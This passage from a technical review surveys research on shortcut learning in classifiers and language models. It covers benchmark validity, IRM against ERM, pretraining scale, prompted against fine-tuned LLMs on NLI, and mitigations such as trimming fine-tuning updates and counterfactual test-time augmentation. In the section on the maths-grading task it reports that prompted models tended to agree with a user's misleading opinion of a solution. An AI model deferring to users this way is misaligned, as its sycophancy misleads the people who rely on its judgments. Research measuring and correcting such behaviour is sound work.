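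Some of the subsets make sense to a human. In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs tend to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras, while the rejected ones look more like the training data, with the animal centred in daylight. A category of pleural conditions was present in 68% of the selected chest X-rays, compared with 61% of all the X-rays, and the share with medical devices also differed. Language and vision models gave inconsistent descriptions when asked what set the selected images apart.

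Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues have released the subsets and recommend testing new methods on them. Comparing mitigation methods with ERM on these subsets would be more informative than the correlations alone, especially if the comparison also covered the rest of the test data.

### Benchmarks that disagree with each other

A related problem is that benchmarks for worst-group accuracy rank methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the published SubpopBench results across datasets. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++.

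They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure:** a model trained by ERM should be much less accurate on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity, so Bell and colleagues define a statistic, K, for how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut. They train one model by ERM and another with the groups reweighted to count equally, and compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

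K = ln [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ERM model)].

For a single example, if the reweighted model gives the correct label a probability of 60% and the ERM model gives it 20%, the result is ln 3, or 1.10. A high K means discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot. If K is near zero, the group is either hard for some other reason or not hard at all.

K depends on the model as well as the data. A shortcut matters more when it is strongly associated with the label, when the model can detect it easily, and when the core feature is hard to learn. Counting how often the shortcut and the label occur together measures only the first of these. For example, a network given greyscale images can't use colour in Colored MNIST, however well colour predicts the label. In Waterbirds, Bell and colleagues found that K fell when they added noise only to the backgrounds and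 rose when they added it only to the birds.

The table gives their results for some of the benchmarks. The middle columns are standard deviations in percentage points, for ERM across groups and for worst-group accuracy across methods. The last column shows how strongly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups (ERM) | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
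|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (objects on varied backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so reweighting made the model worse on its hardest group. This helps explain the disagreement with Waterbirds, since there is no particular reason to expect a method that corrects reliance on a shortcut to help when a shortcut isn't the main difficulty.

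MultiNLI meets the first two requirements and fails the third, but that failure is weak evidence against it. Bell and colleagues used BERT for the text benchmarks and an image network for the rest, and they note that K values from different kinds of model aren't comparable. MultiNLI can therefore be compared only with CivilComments, the one other text benchmark, and a single comparison can't show whether agreement falls with distance. For the same reason, they left CivilComments out when they tested K as a guide to choosing methods.

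In that test, they took each remaining dataset in turn, found the benchmark with the closest K, and used the method that had done best there. That method had the highest worst-group accuracy, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets. But choosing methods this way beat using group DRO everywhere by only about 0.35 points on average, with a gain of 2.2 on NICO++ and a loss of 3.6 on MetaShift.

### What happens when the shortcut does reverse?

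Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on text under the kind of shift it was designed for. They created a shortcut in three ways. In the first, they inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the", and the inserted word usually matched the label. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and an inserted feature. In the third, they resampled the data so that an existing feature, such as the length of a film's plot description, went with one label more often than the other.

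Each shortcut was completely reversed in the test data, so the inserted words, for instance, never matched the label there.

| Source of the shortcut | Texts | In-distribution accuracy, ERM → IRM | Accuracy with shortcut reversed, ERM → IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word chosen by label | Book reviews | 81.4 → 75.8 | 11.7 → 67.2 |
| Word chosen by label | News articles | 81.0 → 76.9 | 41.7 → 79.8 |
| Word chosen by label | Film plots | 81.2 → 79.0 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
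| Hidden common cause | Book reviews | 86.9 → 83.3 | 50.1 → 63.8 |
| Hidden common cause | News articles | 86.2 → 74.5 | 24.4 → 69.9 |
| Hidden common cause | Film plots | 74.0 → 71.8 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Resampling | Book reviews | 84.3 → 78.8 | 54.4 → 72.1 |
| Resampling | News articles | 92.6 → 88.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 |
| Resampling | Film plots | 79.4 → 71.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

Most of IRM's gains on the reversed data are far larger than any on DomainBed or WILDS, but IRM lost in-distribution accuracy in all nine settings.

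IRM can beat ERM without a complete reversal of the shortcut. In the settings with inserted words or resampling, the shortcut was right 80% of the time on average in training. If accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples stays the same as their proportions change, interpolating between the two accuracy columns shows that IRM overtakes ERM when the shortcut's reliability falls below a threshold between 51% and 77%, depending on the setting. A drop of less than 10 percentage points would be enough with the inserted words, but with resampled news articles the shortcut would have to become almost uninformative.

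Grunenwald and colleagues also used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in online biographies. They trained classifiers to separate pairs of professions, such as physicians and nurses, and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. When the correlation was fully reversed in testing, ERM averaged 43.4% accuracy over ten pairs and IRM averaged 78.8%. ERM did worst when the two professions had similar descriptions, because the text then contained fewer clues other than gender. Here too, the researchers chose the strength of the correlation and reversed it themselves.

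The experiments favoured IRM in several ways. The researchers trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen pretrained language model, DistilBERT. This compares the two objectives cleanly, but people usually fine-tune the whole network. Grunenwald and colleagues warn that a large network may satisfy the IRM penalty without generalising any better. The researchers also added wrong labels in some settings to weaken the core feature, and chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy on reversed data, which a user wouldn't normally have.

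The results for hidden common causes are also less certain than they appear in the table. In the separate experiment used to choose the penalty, ERM did better than IRM on all three datasets for this kind of shortcut, at every level of label noise. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures with the main results. For the other two kinds of shortcut, IRM usually beat ERM by a wide margin, whichever penalty the researchers used.

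### How often do real shifts reverse a shortcut?

A defender of the usual tests can accept all of this and reply that natural shifts seldom reverse a shortcut. The clues in MultiNLI's hypotheses were almost as reliable in new genres as in familiar ones, and brand names from kitchen reviews mostly disappear from film reviews rather than predicting the opposite sentiment there. If such shifts are typical, a benchmark with accuracy on the line is a fair sample of what a deployed classifier will face, and ERM's good results there are real. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this view, in which a correlation that holds in aggregate isn't spurious.

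The reply also limits what a better benchmark could show. Stanford HAI reports that the audit's first recommendation is to prioritise datasets without accuracy on the line. A benchmark built from these datasets would help show which methods can resist a harmful shortcut. But it would contain mostly the shifts on which ERM fails, so a method's average lead over ERM there would be weak evidence of its lead in ordinary use.

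Misspecified benchmarks cannot account for all the disappointing results either. The shifts in WILDS were hard for ERM, but the other methods did no better on them. IRM's gain on DomainBed's Colored MNIST depended on using test data to select models.

Still, some harmful shifts are predictable from how people collected the data. Stanford HAI describes a classifier for collapsed lungs that learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A hospital would want to use the classifier before treatment, when patients don't yet have a tube. If it relied on tubes, it would miss the patients the hospital needs to find, and a test set collected in the same way as the training data would not reveal this.

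A shortcut can also do harm even when its overall reliability doesn't change. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an association between gender and occupation found in both the training and the test data. A recommendation system that relies on it may be accurate on average in both, but its errors will fall mainly on people whose occupation is unusual for their gender. Average accuracy is the wrong measure for someone concerned about those people, even if the benchmark represents real use perfectly.

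## Do larger pretrained models change the answer?

Larger pretrained models partly change the answer. Switching to a larger or more extensively pretrained model often raises accuracy on new data by more than a mitigation method does. Current language models can also do natural language inference and sentiment analysis from a prompt, without fine-tuning on a dataset full of shortcuts. But fine-tuning can still teach these models a shortcut, and mitigation then helps a great deal if the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses in the new data.

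### Pretraining and the conflicting examples

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, the challenge set that tests whether models rely on word overlap. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text.

| Model, trained by ERM | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS |
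|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random starting weights | None | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-base raised HANS accuracy by 11.6 points and MultiNLI accuracy by 2.9. Most mitigation methods improve BERT's HANS accuracy by less than that, and they usually lose a little accuracy on MultiNLI. In the 2026 experiments by Ravuru and Srivastava, the best method that preserved BERT's accuracy on entailments reached only 65.0% on HANS.

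Training time explains some of the difference between these studies. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 20 epochs. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. An earlier BERT-base model with ordinary fine-tuning had scored 53.8% on HANS, nearly 9 points less than theirs. If an ERM baseline was trained only briefly, that may therefore explain part of another method's lead over it.

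The pretrained models did better because they learned more from a few conflicting examples. Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailments in MultiNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, less than 0.2% of the training data. They then removed non-entailments from the training set, starting with those with the highest word overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models did little better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples had almost no effect.

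This also explains why pretraining helps with some shortcuts and not others. On PAWS, whose question pairs share the same words in a different order, RoBERTa-large scored 39.5% after training on ordinary question pairs, no better than the 40.6% scored by BERT without pretraining. The training set contained 247 conflicting examples, but PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on each challenge set, accuracy soon reached 100% on HANS, but the models had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS even with nearly 12,000 examples.

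Training on related datasets at the same time had a similarly uneven effect. On HANS, it raised BERT-base from 62.5% to 68.2% but slightly lowered RoBERTa-base, to 72.8%. On PAWS, where both models were still weak, both gained about 9 to 10 points. A method that helps a weak model may therefore add nothing to a stronger one that has already learned the same thing. However, InterpoLL still helped larger models on HANS.

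### Choosing a network or a training method

In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared the choice of pretrained network with the choice of training method for images. They trained 1,330 models from seven pretrained networks on five datasets, using group DRO, CORAL and ERM with three kinds of augmentation. The table gives ranges of average accuracy for three of the datasets, with accuracy measured on the worst group for Waterbirds and the satellite images.

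| Dataset | Worst to best network, averaged over methods | Worst to best method, averaged over networks |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.7–89.5 | 82.4–88.0 |
| Satellite images (worst region) | 35.3–39.3 | 36.6–37.7 |
| Tissue slides (new hospital) | 82.2–94.3 | 90.3–91.4 |

The network mattered more on all three datasets. One trained to fill in hidden parts of images did best on the satellite images and tissue slides, while one trained on a larger set of labelled photographs did best on Waterbirds. The weakest network on the tissue slides was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Wiles and colleagues also used a pretrained ResNet-50, which may be why they found that pretraining didn't help on the slides.

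Liu and colleagues report that ERM with a suitable network and augmentation matched the best published results on all five datasets. On Waterbirds, however, they sampled the four groups equally, which is group reweighting and not ERM in the usual sense. Their summary also lists ERM's worst-group accuracy there as 92.6%, but the detailed results give that figure for group DRO and at most 91.5% for ERM. Averaged over the seven networks, group DRO beat the best version of ERM on Waterbirds by 1.7 points. So mitigation still helped a better network on this dataset, where the shortcut is known and strong. On the satellite images and tissue slides, group DRO was within a point of the best ERM average.

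### Prompted models and fine-tuned models

A prompted language model receives an instruction, and perhaps a few worked examples, but its weights don't change, so it has less opportunity to pick up the shortcuts of a particular training set. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, compared prompting with fine-tuning across 21 models and more than 14,000 domain shifts. For sentiment, the domains were five kinds of Amazon product and airline reviews. For NLI, they were the genres of MultiNLI.

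The table gives F1 on a subset of three domains per task. DeBERTa-large, another relative of BERT, was the best fine-tuned model. For the prompted models, "new domain" means that the four examples in the prompt came from a different domain than the test text.

| Model | Sentiment, same domain | Sentiment, new domain | NLI, same domain | NLI, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 95.5 | 91.7 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
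| GPT-4, prompted | 95.2 | 94.7 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 92.1 | 92.9 | 72.9 | 71.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 94.1 | 93.9 | 56.6 | 56.3 |

All three prompted models beat the fine-tuned one on sentiment in new domains, but none did on NLI. The fine-tuned model could still have relied on shortcuts for NLI and done well, because, as described earlier, the clues in MultiNLI are almost as reliable in one genre as in another.

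Calderon and colleagues also point out that a fall in accuracy may only mean the new domain is harder. They therefore compare each model with one trained on, or prompted with, examples from the new domain. By this measure, the fine-tuned DeBERTa-large lost up to 10.2 points on sentiment and GPT-4 up to 2.0, so harder reviews alone do not explain DeBERTa-large's fall in accuracy. Larger fine-tuned models generally lost less on classification tasks.

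The test sets in BOSS are further from the training data. Yuan and colleagues compared two sizes of T5 with two OpenAI models prompted with examples from the training dataset. The averages below cover three new datasets per task.

| Model | Amazon | New sentiment sets | MultiNLI | New NLI sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller T5, fine-tuned | 90.9 | 57.5 | 89.4 | 45.5 |
| T5 with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 90.6 | 58.7 | 90.6 | 51.9 |
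| text-davinci-003, prompted | 84.6 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 87.8 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 49.5 |

The larger T5 scored 1.2 points higher on the new sentiment sets and 6.4 points higher on the new NLI sets, more than any of the five robustness methods gained in the same benchmark. Prompting gained about 15 points on sentiment, nearly all of it from tweets and DynaSent. On film reviews, the two prompted models were within about two points of the fine-tuned T5. Part of this gain may have little to do with shortcuts, because a model fine-tuned on Amazon learns where that dataset separates neutral reviews from the rest, and the other datasets may separate them at a different point.

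Yuan and colleagues also measured accuracy on new data while varying model size, training time and the amount of training data. For sentiment analysis, it rose steadily with accuracy on Amazon, similar to the "accuracy on the line" pattern found for images. For models trained on MultiNLI and tested on ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool models, accuracy on ANLI first fell and then rose as accuracy on MultiNLI increased. They suggest that models of medium ability learn shortcuts such as word overlap, while stronger ones learn more of the actual task. However, the ANLI scores ranged only from about 28% to 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence.

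A further problem with these comparisons, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the prompted models may have seen the test datasets during pretraining. In that case, the data was new only to the fine-tuned models.

### Current models on NLI

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models in November 2026, along with fine-tuned RoBERTa. Besides ordinary accuracy, they measured how much survived when they deleted every noun from both sentences. If chance is c and accuracy falls from s to s′, the share retained is

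R = 100 · (s′ − c) / (s − c).

RoBERTa, for instance, scored 87.8% on MultiNLI and kept 72% of its advantage over chance, which corresponds to about 73% accuracy without nouns.

| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI | Retained without nouns, MultiNLI | Retained without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68 | 14 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 70 | 19 |
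| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 56 | 26 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 71.8 | 77.9 | 43 | 38 |

Three of the prompted models slightly beat RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI, even though RoBERTa had been trained on that dataset. On ANLI, Qwen3.8-27B scored 19 points higher than a RoBERTa-large model whose training data included ANLI. No mitigation method discussed so far has produced a gain that large on human-written NLI data. But scale alone doesn't guarantee such a gain, since OLMo 3 7B is far larger than RoBERTa-large and scored lower on ANLI.

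Most of the language models kept much more of their accuracy on MultiNLI than on ANLI. Memorisation could produce this pattern if the models had seen the original test items in pretraining and could still recognise them when damaged. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public pretraining corpus for the OLMo models and found the premises of 21% of MultiNLI items and over 70% of items in the first two rounds of ANLI. The corpus contained few of the long hypotheses from either dataset. Across 80 comparisons, items whose premises were in the corpus were no more robust on average than the others.

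They also built 368 new items, mostly from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Some imitated MultiNLI's style and others avoided its best-known clues. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items than on the others. When the researchers instead removed function words such as "not", which carry many of the clues, the advantage reversed.

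This is good evidence that large language models can use the clues in MultiNLI. It doesn't show how often the models rely on those clues when the sentences are intact, because a model that must answer without the nouns has little else to use. Grok 4.7 retained about as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI, but that result comes from only one reasoning model and the first 400 items of each task.

### Fine-tuning can bring a shortcut back

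Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, give an extreme example with IMDb film reviews. They added a fixed marker to every negative training review and to no positive one. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters classified about 88% of reviews correctly on a test set where the marker was equally common in both classes. Fine-tuning made the model follow the marker instead. Its accuracy fell to about 51%, and was 83 points lower when the marker was misleading than when it was right.

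Imperfect shortcuts can have the same effect. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, fine-tuned six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to tell attorneys' biographies from paralegals'. Gender was 95% predictive of occupation in the training data, and the correlation was reversed in the test data. The average AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.762 when they only prompted the models and 0.378 after fine-tuning on the occupation labels.

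A pretrained model can also rely on a shortcut before any fine-tuning. In the same paper's other task, models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. Each input ended with a user's opinion of the solution. When the opinions were misleading, the prompted models' AUC was only 0.113, because they tended to agree with the user.

### Trimming the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii propose removing shortcuts after fine-tuning, without further training. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the update ΔW. A singular value decomposition writes this update as a sum of simple patterns,

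ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ,

ordered by their size σᵢ. They keep only the largest patterns and add them back to the original weights. Their hypothesis is that the largest patterns mostly serve the task and that the shortcut depends more on the smaller ones.

The paper tests this on three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four datasets, measuring the gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut helps and examples where it misleads. Its headline result is that this gap shrinks up to fivefold on CivilComments, with a loss of less than 2 points of accuracy. But in its detailed results, the largest reduction within that limit is 68%, or about threefold, for the smallest model on CivilComments. The smallest reduction is 23%, for Gemma 3 1B on MultiNLI.

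Keeping the smallest patterns or a random selection worked less well, so the order matters. But the best settings kept only 5% to 20% of the patterns, which discards much of the update. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that some of the improvement may therefore come from moving the model back towards its original weights. With the IMDb marker, trimming could only help in this way, because fine-tuning had taught the model nothing useful.

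Trimming the update doesn't require group labels, but using the size of the gap to choose how much of the update to keep does. The accuracy figures also come from validation sets with balanced groups. If half the examples in such a set are aligned and half are conflicting, and accuracy stays constant while the gap shrinks, the model must lose as much accuracy on aligned examples as it gains on conflicting ones. In that case, by the formula in the first section, trimming raises accuracy only where the shortcut is wrong more often than right.

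### Averaging over edited inputs

Matton and colleagues leave the model unchanged and edit the input instead. Their method, counterfactual test-time augmentation, works on a known shortcut:

1. Make one version of the input for each value of the shortcut. In the occupation task, a language model rewrites the biography as being about a man and as being about a woman.
2. Ask the classifier for a prediction on each version.
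3. Average the predictions, either equally or with weights based on how probable the classifier finds each version of the text.

In the first section's worked example, suppose the core feature points to a positive label. The ERM classifier gives that label a probability of 98.7% if the shortcut agrees and 17.4% if it doesn't. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 58%, whichever shortcut value the original input had. The prediction then follows the core feature, although the correct probability is 80%. Matton and colleagues prove that, under the same independence assumption, averaging with any fixed weights ranks examples as well as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut, even though the probabilities are usually wrong.

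The table gives AUC on the reversed test data. A procedure called Select-CTTA chose the weights without using labels. The fine-tuned models trained only on the labels, not on the text of the inputs.

| Model | Maths grading | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Prompted, with averaging | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Plain fine-tuning, with averaging | 0.676 | 0.945 |
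| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |

Mitigation helps these models. On occupation, averaging raised the worst result to match training on balanced data, well above prompting alone. Fine-tuning must therefore have taught the models a good deal about the two occupations, but the gender shortcut masked it. Similarly, DFR found useful bird features in networks that relied on the background.

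The tests favoured the method, since the researchers knew the shortcut and reversed it completely. The tests also didn't include sentiment analysis or NLI, where a vague pattern such as word overlap would be harder to edit without changing the label. Like other ways of removing a shortcut, averaging lowers accuracy where the shortcut is still reliable. But because the classifier doesn't change, a user can start averaging when the shortcut begins to fail and stop if it becomes reliable again.
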